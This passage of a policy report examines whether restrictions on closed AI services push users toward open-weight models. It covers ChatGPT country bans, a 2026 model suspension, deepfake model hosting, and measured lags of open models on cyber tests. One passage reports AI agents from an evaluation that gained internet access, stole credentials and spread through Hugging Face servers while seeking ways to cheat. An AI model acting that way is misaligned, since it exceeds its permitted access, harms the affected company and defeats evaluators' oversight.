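OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and China also restricts access itself. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists in these countries used it less than scientists elsewhere. They could not observe use directly, so they trained a classifier to recognise abstracts that ChatGPT had rewritten, partly from words that early versions overused, such as "delve". They then applied it to preprints, papers posted online before formal publication.

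ChatGPT was the only major chatbot of its kind open to the public from its launch in November 2022 until early February 2023. In that period, the share of preprints the classifier flagged did not differ significantly between countries with and without legal access. Over the full period to March 2024, the share flagged was higher in countries without access, by 7.9 percentage points for biomedical preprints and 2.2 points for preprints in computing, physics and related fields. By August 2023, estimated use was about 22% in preprints from China and 11% in those from countries with legal access.

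The early result is less informative than the later one. The regression figures imply that the classifier flagged only about 3% of biomedical preprints in those first ten weeks, compared with about 2% before ChatGPT existed, presumably by mistake. Real use was so low that its complete absence in the restricted countries would have been hard to detect. The gap in August 2023 is much too large to explain this way, and it opened before the first major Chinese chatbot, Baidu's Ernie Bot, became available to the general public at the end of that month.

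The study shows that many scientists in China used ChatGPT, or something that wrote very like it, without legal access. Its stronger conclusion, that the restriction was ineffective, depends on how much they would have used it with legal access. Scientists who publish in English as a second language have more reason than most to want help with writing. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, and again found that use was higher, by 2.2 points, where ChatGPT was unavailable. But more than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, so this mostly compares China with its neighbours, which differ from it in many ways besides access to ChatGPT. Unlike Italy, China had no period with access to serve as a baseline.

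Users most likely found ways to reach the same service again. Bao and colleagues describe a trade in ready-made accounts, foreign phone numbers and proxy servers that grew up soon after the launch. OpenAI began its additional measures against users in unsupported countries only in July 2024, after the study period. The results therefore describe a loosely enforced restriction on people who were unusually able and motivated to get round it.

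### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The closest test of the displacement argument with recent models came in June 2026. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model for a limited group of customers. Three days later the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), a US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department.

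The order applied only to foreigners, but Anthropic suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day after a 19-day closure. A study of this period therefore measures the effect of a worldwide closure rather than of the rule as written.

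Two features of the case limit what it can show about displacement. Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so customers could find a replacement without leaving the company or even changing software. Fable 5 had also been out for only three days, which is hardly long enough for anyone to come to depend on it. A planned price change further complicates the case. According to MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026), subscribers could use Fable 5 under their existing plans only until 22 June, after which Anthropic planned to charge for it separately. For the last eight days of the suspension, many subscribers would therefore have had to pay extra for the model even without the government's action.

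It is also unclear how much capability the order removed. Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards to find software flaws, and argued that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. Anthropic is an interested party, but if its account is correct, users could still easily get the capability that prompted the order without turning to an open-weight model.

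### What 297 developers did

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) tracked 297 GitHub users who had adopted Fable 5 in its first three days. The study's main question was whether a better model helps people get more done, but its data also show what these users switched to. The unit of analysis is the pull request, a proposed change to a project's code that someone accepts or rejects. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, can add a line naming Claude as co-author, often with the specific model, and some developers include this line in the pull request's description.

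While Fable 5 was available, 82.3% of the group's marked pull requests named it. During the suspension, its share fell to 0.9%, and 74.6% named Opus 4.8, the strongest Anthropic model still available. In the two weeks after access returned, Fable 5's share was 26.9%.

These percentages are all shares of the pull requests that carried a Claude line. The table shows how small a minority of all pull requests these were. Its last row is the product of the two rows above it.

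| | Before release, 26 May–9 June | Available, 9–12 June | Suspended, 15–30 June | Restored, 2–15 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pull requests by the group | 21,377 | 9,202 | 24,399 | 21,929 |
| Share carrying a Claude line | 6.7% | 16.5% | 6.7% | 8.1% |
| Share of marked ones naming Fable 5 | None | 82.3% | 0.9% | 26.9% |
| Share of all pull requests naming Fable 5 | None | About 14% | Under 0.1% | About 2% |

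A developer who moved from Fable 5 to an open-weight model would normally have stopped adding the Claude line and so dropped out of the marked sample. The 74.6% figure is therefore the share of work still labelled as Claude's that named Opus 4.8, not the share of developers who chose Opus 4.8 over every other model. Of the 253 developers who opened pull requests during the suspension, only 84 opened one with a Claude line.

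That leaves nearly 22,800 pull requests from those two weeks whose origin is unknown. If developers had made 5% of them with open models, that would be about 1,140, almost as many as the 1,220 or so that named Opus 4.8. Nothing in the study suggests they did. Many were probably Claude's work too, because the tool usually records the model in the code's history rather than the description. In a separate sample of merged pull requests whose history named a Claude model, Hua found that only 1% also named it in the description. The data therefore can't distinguish a large move to open models from no move at all.

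The fall in marked work from 16.5% to 6.7% doesn't show that developers left Claude, because 6.7% was also the share before Fable 5 came out. Hua picked these developers because they had used Fable 5 in the three days between its release and the fall, which guaranteed that the group's use would look high then and lower afterwards. They also opened about twice as many pull requests a day in that period as in the preceding two weeks. A return to normal after the excitement of a launch would produce the same pattern without anybody switching to a competitor.

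The 26.9% figure understates the return to Fable 5, because a third of the marked pull requests in July mentioned Claude without naming a model, mostly due to one developer's custom footer. Among those that named a model, Fable 5's share was about 41%. That is still only half its earlier level, but the suspension is only one possible reason. Anthropic released another model, Sonnet 5, on 30 June, the American holiday of 4 July fell in the first week, and until 7 July subscribers could use no more than half their weekly allowance on Fable 5.

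The evidence on productivity is more complete because it does not depend entirely on the labels. The group opened 4.8 pull requests per developer per day before the release, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 afterwards. Hua also compared the group with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but not Fable 5. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of pull requests accepted within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3. When Hua repeated the comparison using all the developers' pull requests, labelled or not, the estimate was 0.5 points.

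Acceptance is a lenient test, because in a sample of about 2,000 pull requests, developers accepted 95% of their own. Even so, these developers seem to have lost little they could not replace. This may explain why the closure caused little visible disruption, and it makes the case a poor test of what people do when they lose something they need. Someone whose second choice works nearly as well has no reason to rent a server and install an open-weight model.

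No similar study exists of Mythos 5's customers, who had access to the less restricted version and might have found it harder to replace.

### The fall in closed models' share on OpenRouter

The usage figures that best fit the displacement argument come from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests from customers' software to models from many companies. According to an AFP report in the newspaper Dawn, the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI there fell from 55% to 33% between January and June 2026, and DeepSeek's open models had taken a clear lead. The report presents this alongside the government's moves to restrict access, and includes interviews with people who had become more interested in open models because of those moves.

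The suspension probably accounts for little of the fall. Fable 5 did not exist in January, so removing it could not by itself push the three companies below the 55% share they held then. The suspension could have lowered their share indirectly if customers lost confidence in American suppliers and moved other work away too. But more than five of the six months had passed by 12 June, so if the decline was steady, about nine-tenths of it came before the order.

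Two endpoints can't establish that it was steady, and customers had at least two other reasons to leave. One was price. Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Dawn reports that open models had already been gaining users because closed ones kept getting more expensive. OpenRouter's customers pay for every request, so they notice price increases more than subscribers would. The other reason was GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Zhipu released at around the time of the suspension. It came close to the leading closed models on several tests. Zhipu must have started training it well before the order, so it was not a response to the closure.

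These explanations imply different patterns over time. Rising prices would cause a gradual decline that began long before 12 June and continued after 1 July. The release of GLM-5.2 would increase that one model's share from its release date, and the gain would persist after Fable 5 returned. The suspension would cause a sudden drop in Anthropic's share on 12 June, followed by at least a partial recovery in July. Weekly shares for each model could separate these explanations fairly well, although the second half of June would be hard to interpret because the suspension overlapped with the release of GLM-5.2. Shortly after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI also agreed to let the government approve each customer for its newest model, GPT-5.6, which added a second restriction in the same few weeks.

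A share also doesn't measure the amount of use. If total traffic on OpenRouter doubled between January and June, the three companies' traffic would have grown by a fifth, from 55 units to 66, even though their share fell to 33%. The open models would then have attracted new use without displacing any existing use. Some of the other 67% also belongs to closed models sold by several smaller companies.

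Finally, OpenRouter's customers have already chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they probably react to a closure faster than a company with a contract and an approved supplier. Because hosting companies still run the open models these customers use, even a real shift to open models on OpenRouter would be a smaller loss of control than a shift to models on people's own machines.

The interviews in the AFP report are more direct evidence of motive. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music start-up, said losing Fable 5 was a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, head of the software company Barndoor AI, said customers used to commit to Anthropic or OpenAI, but now "no one buys only one". Both describe plausible ways a closure could encourage displacement, but AFP does not report that either man moved his company's work to an open model because of the closure.

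### Short closures and lasting ones

In each case, people seem to have preferred the replacement that required the least change. Some Italians and many Chinese scientists found a way back to ChatGPT, and Fable 5 users whose work can be traced mostly switched to another model from the same company. This is good evidence for substitution. But none of the studies measured a move to open-weight models, so they provide almost no support for the claim that closures push people towards channels that are harder to govern. They also provide little evidence against it, because two of them date from a time when open models were weak and the third could not have detected such a move.

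A closure of a few weeks is a particularly poor guide to whether people would eventually adopt open models, because adopting one takes time at the start. Suppose a programmer needs 16 hours to set up an open-weight model and adapt her work to it, and that it then saves her 15 minutes a day compared with the best closed model still available. She recovers the time after 64 working days, or about three months. She should therefore switch immediately if the closure is permanent, but wait if she expects it to end within a month.

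This calculation depends on how long people expect a closure to last, and in June 2026 they had reason to be unsure. Anthropic told customers that it believed the order was a misunderstanding and was trying to restore access quickly. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were less confident. In late June, the 33 participants in the question *What will be the access status of Claude Fable and Mythos* gave only a 25% chance that both models would be open to everyone on 1 September. Anyone who shared that view had some reason to prepare for a long absence, so the suspension is slightly more informative than its length suggests, although most users probably don't consult forecasting sites.

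Suppliers also need time to respond. Nobody can train a competitive model in 19 days, or in the four weeks of the Italian ban, so neither case tests whether a closure leads someone to build a replacement. A study covering only the first 19 days after kino.to closed would have found a large fall in piracy but missed the recovery. AI closures could follow the same course over a longer period.

A longer closure does not necessarily cause more displacement, though. It also gives the authorities or the company time to find and block workarounds, as OpenAI tried to do in 2024, and some users may give up looking. Among these cases, only the restriction on ChatGPT in China and similar countries was long-lasting, and estimated use there rose over 16 months. That suggests workarounds can keep up with growing demand when enforcement is weak, but ChatGPT was spreading almost everywhere over the same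 months.

A short closure may also have effects that appear only after it ends. If Michels is right that companies now want more than one supplier, some will have spent the following months testing open models as a backup, even though Fable 5 was available again. Hua's comparison of Fable 5 users ends on 15 July, two weeks after access returned, which is too early to detect such testing.

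## Observations of open-model platforms and their users

Researchers who study closures start with the service people lost, and often lose track of those people once they leave. Researchers can also look where displaced users would go, such as forums about open models and websites that host the models. Posts, uploads and download counts there are mostly public, though private use is not.

### Why people run their own models

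*Open AI in the Wild*, the study of r/LocalLLaMA, draws on 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments written there between March 2023 and January 2025. The researchers used software to sort the posts by topic, picked the most discussed posts on relevant topics, and labelled passages by theme. One person did all the labelling. The final sample was small, and the paper gives its size as both 134 and 124 posts.

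| Theme | Labelled passages | What members discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Tinkering | 284 | Building tools, experimenting, learning how models work |
| Cost | 144 | Whether owning hardware is cheaper than paying for a service |
| Privacy | 129 | Keeping sensitive data and conversations off other companies' servers |
| Role-play | 42 | Interactive fiction, often erotic |
| Censorship | 34 | Models that refuse requests |
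| Independence | 28 | Avoiding reliance on one supplier |
| Robustness | 28 | Services that change without warning |
| Offline use | 18 | Working without an internet connection |

The numbers are counts of passages, not people, and a passage about cost may be an argument for closed services. One member calculated that processing eight billion tokens at home had cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 from the cheapest hosted service. Another estimated that a new laptop would have to run constantly for six years before it became cheaper than paying OpenAI.

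Members discussed tinkering about eight times as often as they complained about refusals. None of the themes concerns people who came to the forum because a service had closed or their country had blocked one. In the 85 passages that mention regulation, members worried that safety laws would stifle open models. The study therefore offers little evidence that restrictions on closed services had built up this community by early 2025. It doesn't cover the restrictions of 2026, and it probably misses people who tried a local model for a week after losing ChatGPT and gave up without posting.

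Some members expected a black market to develop if Hugging Face and GitHub stopped carrying open models. But one was uneasy about trusting "things from a random torrent", which suggests that even enthusiasts might use open models less in that case.

In 21 passages, members described using both kinds of model, for example a local one for sensitive material and ChatGPT for quick answers. These people could move work to an open model soon after a closure because they have already set one up.

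### Models altered to refuse less

People have altered thousands of text models to refuse fewer requests, but nobody knows how many people use these models. Members of r/LocalLLaMA mentioned using them for horror stories and erotic role-play. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also cites research that found versions built specifically for malicious tasks.

Better counts exist for image models. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) searched eight hosting sites and found 23,947 models whose descriptions advertised something that at least one major host prohibits or restricts. This definition is broad. About three-quarters of the models offered sexual or nude images, which are legal in many countries when they show consenting or imaginary adults, and 38% infringed intellectual property, for example by copying characters. The total also counts each version and each copy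 as a separate model.

Twelve of these models had more than a million downloads each, and the most popular had 19 million. But downloads are a poor measure of use, because one person may download a file several times, or download it once and make thousands of images. Wang and colleagues report an average of 23,023 downloads per model on CivArchive and 1,549 on Civitai, the site most of CivArchive's entries came from. CivArchive only links to files on other sites, so it is unclear what its downloads figure measures.

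Counts based on search terms are even weaker evidence. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face matched terms associated with abusive images. The terms included "realistic" and "girl", which also describe many harmless models.

Many people who use these models may not run them themselves. Wang and colleagues found two companies offering 3,930 of the models through online services. A court could order these services to stop.

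### Civitai's new rules

Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, is the best-documented case of a host tightening its rules. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports that by December 2024 the site had 34,439 models that imitated real people, with about 14.9 million downloads in total. Of about 2,000 such models examined more closely, 96% imitated women. Many descriptions hinted at sexual use, although Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people.

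The supply had grown quickly through the normal spread of the technology, without any closure driving it. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released an open image model called Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December.

Civitai introduced stricter content rules on 23 April 2025 and banned all models of real people in May. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited new legislation and pressure from payment processors. Processors can put this pressure on any site that needs to charge its customers.

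The April change coincided with a surge in copying. More of the models in Wang and colleagues' data date from that month than from any other. CivArchive accounted for 62% of the month's total, and 79% of its entries appeared on 24 April, the day after the new rules. Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the rules may have influenced where developers chose to publish. But every model they found on CivArchive had come from another site, so thousands of entries on one day could easily be a bulk import by archivists. New uploads of such models to Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, so most of their developers seem to have stayed there.

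In response to the ban in May, hundreds of people joined a channel on the chat service Discord to save models from Civitai and upload them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Some shared software that copied the models in batches. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face.

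That is about a tenth of the deleted models, or possibly more, since the archivists were still working and may also have put copies elsewhere. The copies could meet much more than a tenth of the demand. In Hawkins and colleagues' data, the 100 most popular models were 0.3% of the total but had nearly 10% of the downloads. If the archivists saved the popular models first, most users could have found what they wanted among the copies.

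The 5,000 can't be compared directly with the 197 models of real people that Hawkins and colleagues found on Hugging Face in December 2024. They searched only for models with "Flux", "Stable Diffusion" or "SD" in the name and at least 10 downloads a month. This search would have missed the re-uploaded files, which had names such as "Test model".

The rescued models ended up with another large company, Hugging Face. By May 2026, CivArchive linked to 3,820 files there, uploaded by only 424 accounts. Hugging Face could therefore remove a large part of this archive by closing a few hundred accounts. It did not answer 404 Media's questions about whether it would moderate the models. Displacement to a site that chooses not to act is a different problem from displacement to a channel that nobody can control.

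### What removal makes harder

Part of this evidence fits the *International AI Safety Report*'s view that delisting deters many casual users. Before the ban, a visitor to Civitai could type in a celebrity's name and find a model. The same search on Hugging Face would not have found the copies, because they had generic names. To find them, users had to know about a separate website that matched deleted Civitai models with their copies, much as kino.to did for films.

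Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that the material was still not difficult to find, because anyone could use the search tool. This is a fair criticism of Hugging Face, but the journalist had read about the tool, and many of Civitai's former visitors may never have heard of it.

Models in Wang and colleagues' data averaged 1,549 downloads on Civitai, 699 on Hugging Face, 172 on SeaArt and fewer than three on TensorArt, so a model available only on a small site probably reaches far fewer people. But these averages are for different models, and some sites let visitors run models without downloading them.

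A better test would follow the same file before and after its removal. Civitai gave each file a digital fingerprint, which 404 Media used to find the copies. Researchers could use these fingerprints to compare a model's monthly downloads on Civitai with those of its copies on Hugging Face. If the copies had a tenth as many downloads as the original, removal would have deterred many people even though the file survived.

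Some evidence suggests that hosts can keep material out if they act consistently. Civitai prohibited photorealistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there designed to produce them. The company had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for making child abuse images. However, the researchers looked at only part of the site, and people whose uploads Civitai blocked may have gone elsewhere.

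### After MrDeepfakes closed

MrDeepfakes was a website where people shared and requested pornographic images and videos that imitated real people. Reddit's 2018 ban of its forum on the subject led to the site's creation a week later. MrDeepfakes shut down on 5 May 2025, saying that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn its service. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which prohibits publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones.

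*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured weekly activity on 4chan and two other, unnamed forums. For each forum, it compared the deepfake section with a synthetic control, a mix of the forum's other pornographic sections weighted to closely match the deepfake section's activity before the House vote. The gap between the two after the vote is the estimated combined effect of the vote and the closure.

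| Forum and section | Extra posts per week | Extra newly active contributors per week | When the rise became visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | 737 | 111 | Mid-March, before the vote and closure |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | 103 | 11 | Soon after for contributors, mid-June for posts |
| Website B, "Fakes" | 17, not significant | No reliable estimate | No clear change |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65, not significant | No reliable estimate | No clear change |
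| 4chan, adult requests | 3,294 | Unknown, as users are anonymous | After the vote |

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure mainly displaced activity. Activity on these forums did not fall, but the increases seem too large for displacement alone to explain. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. The estimated increase on Website A is more than five times that. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, it had about 2,550 extra newly active contributors, more than MrDeepfakes had ever had. Some of them may be counted twice, because anyone who had not posted for two months counted as newly active. People who had only looked at MrDeepfakes might also have started posting elsewhere, and the site may have been busier than average in its last year.

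A simpler explanation for much of the increase is that AI images were becoming more popular anyway. The synthetic control accounts for changes that affected all of a forum's pornographic sections, but not for those that affected AI images alone. If a better image model raised activity in the deepfake section but not in the comparison sections, the estimate would include that rise in the effect of the closure. The jump in uploads to Civitai after Flux came out shows how large the effect of a new model can be.

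Other events around the same time make the cause harder to identify. Website A's increase began around the March deadline for websites to assess illegal content under the UK's Online Safety Act. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found an increase of similar size when they moved their start date back to that deadline, but they could not separate the effect of the British law from anticipation of the American one. 4chan was offline from 14 to 25 April, which disturbed its trend just before the vote. Civitai's ban also took effect in May, and people who could no longer find a model might have asked other users to make the image instead. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from 4chan's request section, 86% asked for images of this kind, mostly of private individuals.

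The researchers found no evidence that the three forums were removing such images. Their study therefore covers the loss of one site and the prospect of a new law, but not enforcement of that law against the remaining sites.

### A defender who switched to an open model

People on Civitai and MrDeepfakes were already using open models or sharing the results, so neither case involves a move away from closed models. A company that was trying to investigate an attack provides one well-documented example of such a move.

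In July 2026, intruders broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack by autonomous AI agents that collected passwords and other credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading AI models through commercial APIs. Its requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

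This is displacement from closed models to an open one, and the company itself cites the restriction as the reason. The closed services remained available but limited which requests they would accept. The displacement was benign because the user was a defender doing legitimate work.

Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, presents the episode as American safeguards obstructing a company's defence. Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson, writing that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advising defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It also valued keeping the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in-house. A company might choose an open model for that reason alone, as many members of r/LocalLLaMA do, so removing the safeguards would not necessarily have brought such users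 back to hosted models.

When Hugging Face published its account, it did not know which AI model the attackers had used. OpenAI then disclosed that the agents were its own models, which had gained internet access during an evaluation and were looking for information that would help them cheat. Hugging Face had needed an open model to investigate an attack that came from a developer of closed models.

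Hugging Face was unusually well placed to switch because it already had the staff and hardware to run an open model. Commey's distributed defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain a small software project, would have to choose a model, rent machines and learn to run it during the attack. They could pay a company to host the model, but they would then be sending that company the stolen credentials.

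## Measurements of how far open models trail closed ones

When closed services refused Hugging Face's requests, it could turn to GLM-5.2 because that model was good enough for the job. Whether other displaced users would find an adequate substitute depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Several organisations have measured this lag, and their estimates for models released in 2026 range from about three months to about eight. Much of the spread comes from differences in what they tested and how they counted.

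### Two models at the same level

Researchers measure the lag by comparing the release dates of the first closed model and the first open-weight model to reach a given level of performance. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests into one score. GLM-5.2 scored 51 when Zhipu released it in June 2026. GPT-5.4, a closed model, had reached that level 3.4 months earlier.

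Claude Fable 5, then the leading closed model, scored 60. The method can't measure how long open models will take to match that score, because none has done so yet. It measures only how long earlier leads lasted, and the present lead may last longer.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. Two assessments of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai (Zhipu's newer name), imply lags that differ by a factor of two. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared it with earlier closed models on mathematics, science, software and cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested it only on cybersecurity.

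| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Its release date | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Combined cyber score (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 4 months |
| Combined general score (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | About 6 months |
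| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

Zhipu itself placed the model's capability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would make the lag two months at most.

The individual scores help explain the disagreement. On one set of advanced school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, while Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored between 97.1% and 100%. All four models got nearly full marks, so this test can't reveal a lag. On PortBench, which asks a model to rewrite a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and the three closed models scored between 60.7% and 80.1%. CAISI keeps the PortBench tasks private, so developers can't train their models on them. The gap was much smaller on SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing software faults, where GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and the closed models scored between 81.0% and 89.6%.

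CAISI found that DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in April 2026, was roughly level with leading American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but behind them on several from a set CAISI had fixed in advance. DeepSeek's own technical paper put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. CAISI estimated about eight months, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A displaced user's work probably resembles the private tests more than the famous public ones, so the longer estimates may better indicate what that user would lose.

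### Epoch AI's general estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes its estimates less dependent on any one test. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months since January 2023. Its next estimate, covering 1 January to 28 May 2026, was four months.

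For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. It then averaged the time between that date and the day in question. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of them.

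This rule is generous to open models. If an open model must instead have a higher central estimate than the closed model, the average lag grows from four months to six. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). Its uncertainty range runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so a lenient comparison can treat it as level with closed models that have higher central estimates.

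The average gap between the best open and closed models on a given day was 8 index points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Describing open models as "four months behind" therefore rather understates the gap.

Epoch AI thinks the figure may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the index leaves out closed models without enough public results, including unreleased ones. Leaving out unreleased models could mislead anyone studying restrictions. If the leading developers stopped releasing their best models, open models would catch up with the last ones released and the measured lag would shrink, even if the real lag was growing.

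The change from three months to four is too small to establish a trend, especially since the first figure is an average over almost three years and the second covers five months. Individual lags have varied more than the averages. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which is based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called *WeirdML*, reports that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, came four months after OpenAI's closed o1-preview, which introduced the approach.

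### The British cyber tests

General estimates are a poor guide to the particular capabilities that worry governments. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short cyber tasks, such as attacking websites, breaking ciphers and working out how an unfamiliar program functions. They were pitched at people ranging from technically minded beginners to those with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it.

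AISI also tested the models on cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best closed models at cyber tasks, so V4-Pro's lag on this range was at least seven months.

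AISI's overall estimate was four to seven months. It gives the ranges less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them, and because a model may stall on a range either for lack of security skill or because it can't keep to a long plan. A displaced attacker would need a model that can do both, so the larger gap on the ranges may be closer to the gap in practice. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, as determined users would, so its tests may overstate the gap.

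In internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. It appears to have narrowed substantially since then, but GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro had caught up only with closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest advances in cyber capability that AISI had recorded since it began testing in 2023. AISI warned that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will reproduce those advances.

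The open models were also cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. A full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. One Opus run on the range cost as much as about 70 V4-Pro runs. V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on short tasks that both always solved. Repeated runs wouldn't help much if V4-Pro always stalled at the same step, but for tasks it can do, the lower price might attract users even if no developer were restricted.

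Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed ones while the difference in what they can do grows. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study of 291 tasks that measured how long a cyber task, in human working time, a model can handle. That length had been doubling every 5.7 months since 2024. Closed models could handle tasks of roughly three hours, and open models, which trailed by about 5.7 months, could handle tasks about half as long. If both trends continued for a year, closed models would reach about 13 hours and open ones 6.5, so the difference would grow from 1.5 hours to 6.5.

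### Kimi K3 and exploit development

A month after GLM-5.2 came out, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, initially as a hosted service, with the weights due by 27 July. In a joint evaluation, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found it clearly better than GLM-5.2 at cyber tasks but far behind the leading American models.

Part of the evaluation used ExploitBench, which gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into an exploit, a working method of attack, and scores points for each stage it reaches. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models averaged 76.2%, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%. The highest stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The American models reached it for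 20 of the 41 flaws on average, and Kimi K3 reached it for none.

Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if given initial access. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no confirmed successes on the hardest set of problems.

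The joint evaluation reports gaps in scores and doesn't convert them into months. The Decoder considers the gaps consistent with a lag of four to seven months, but a score of 32% against 76% could reflect many different lags, depending on how quickly the closed models improved.

The institutes tested the American models with system-level safeguards off to measure their maximum capabilities, but the public gets versions with safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of its attack attempts. CAISI had earlier found that GLM-5.2 refused none of ten exploit-development tasks, though it refused most openly malicious requests. For an attacker without special access, an open model that scores 32% may be more useful than a closed one that could score 76% but refuses to help. The measured gap therefore matters more to trusted customers who lose access to an unrestricted model than to attackers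 who never had it.

### Estimates from the end of 2026

The later figures do not suggest that open models were about to catch up. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, 2026) used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index and found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on it in October, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. This lag is towards the top of the range from July, but the two estimates use different tests, so they aren't evidence that the lag widened. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling furniture from photographs.

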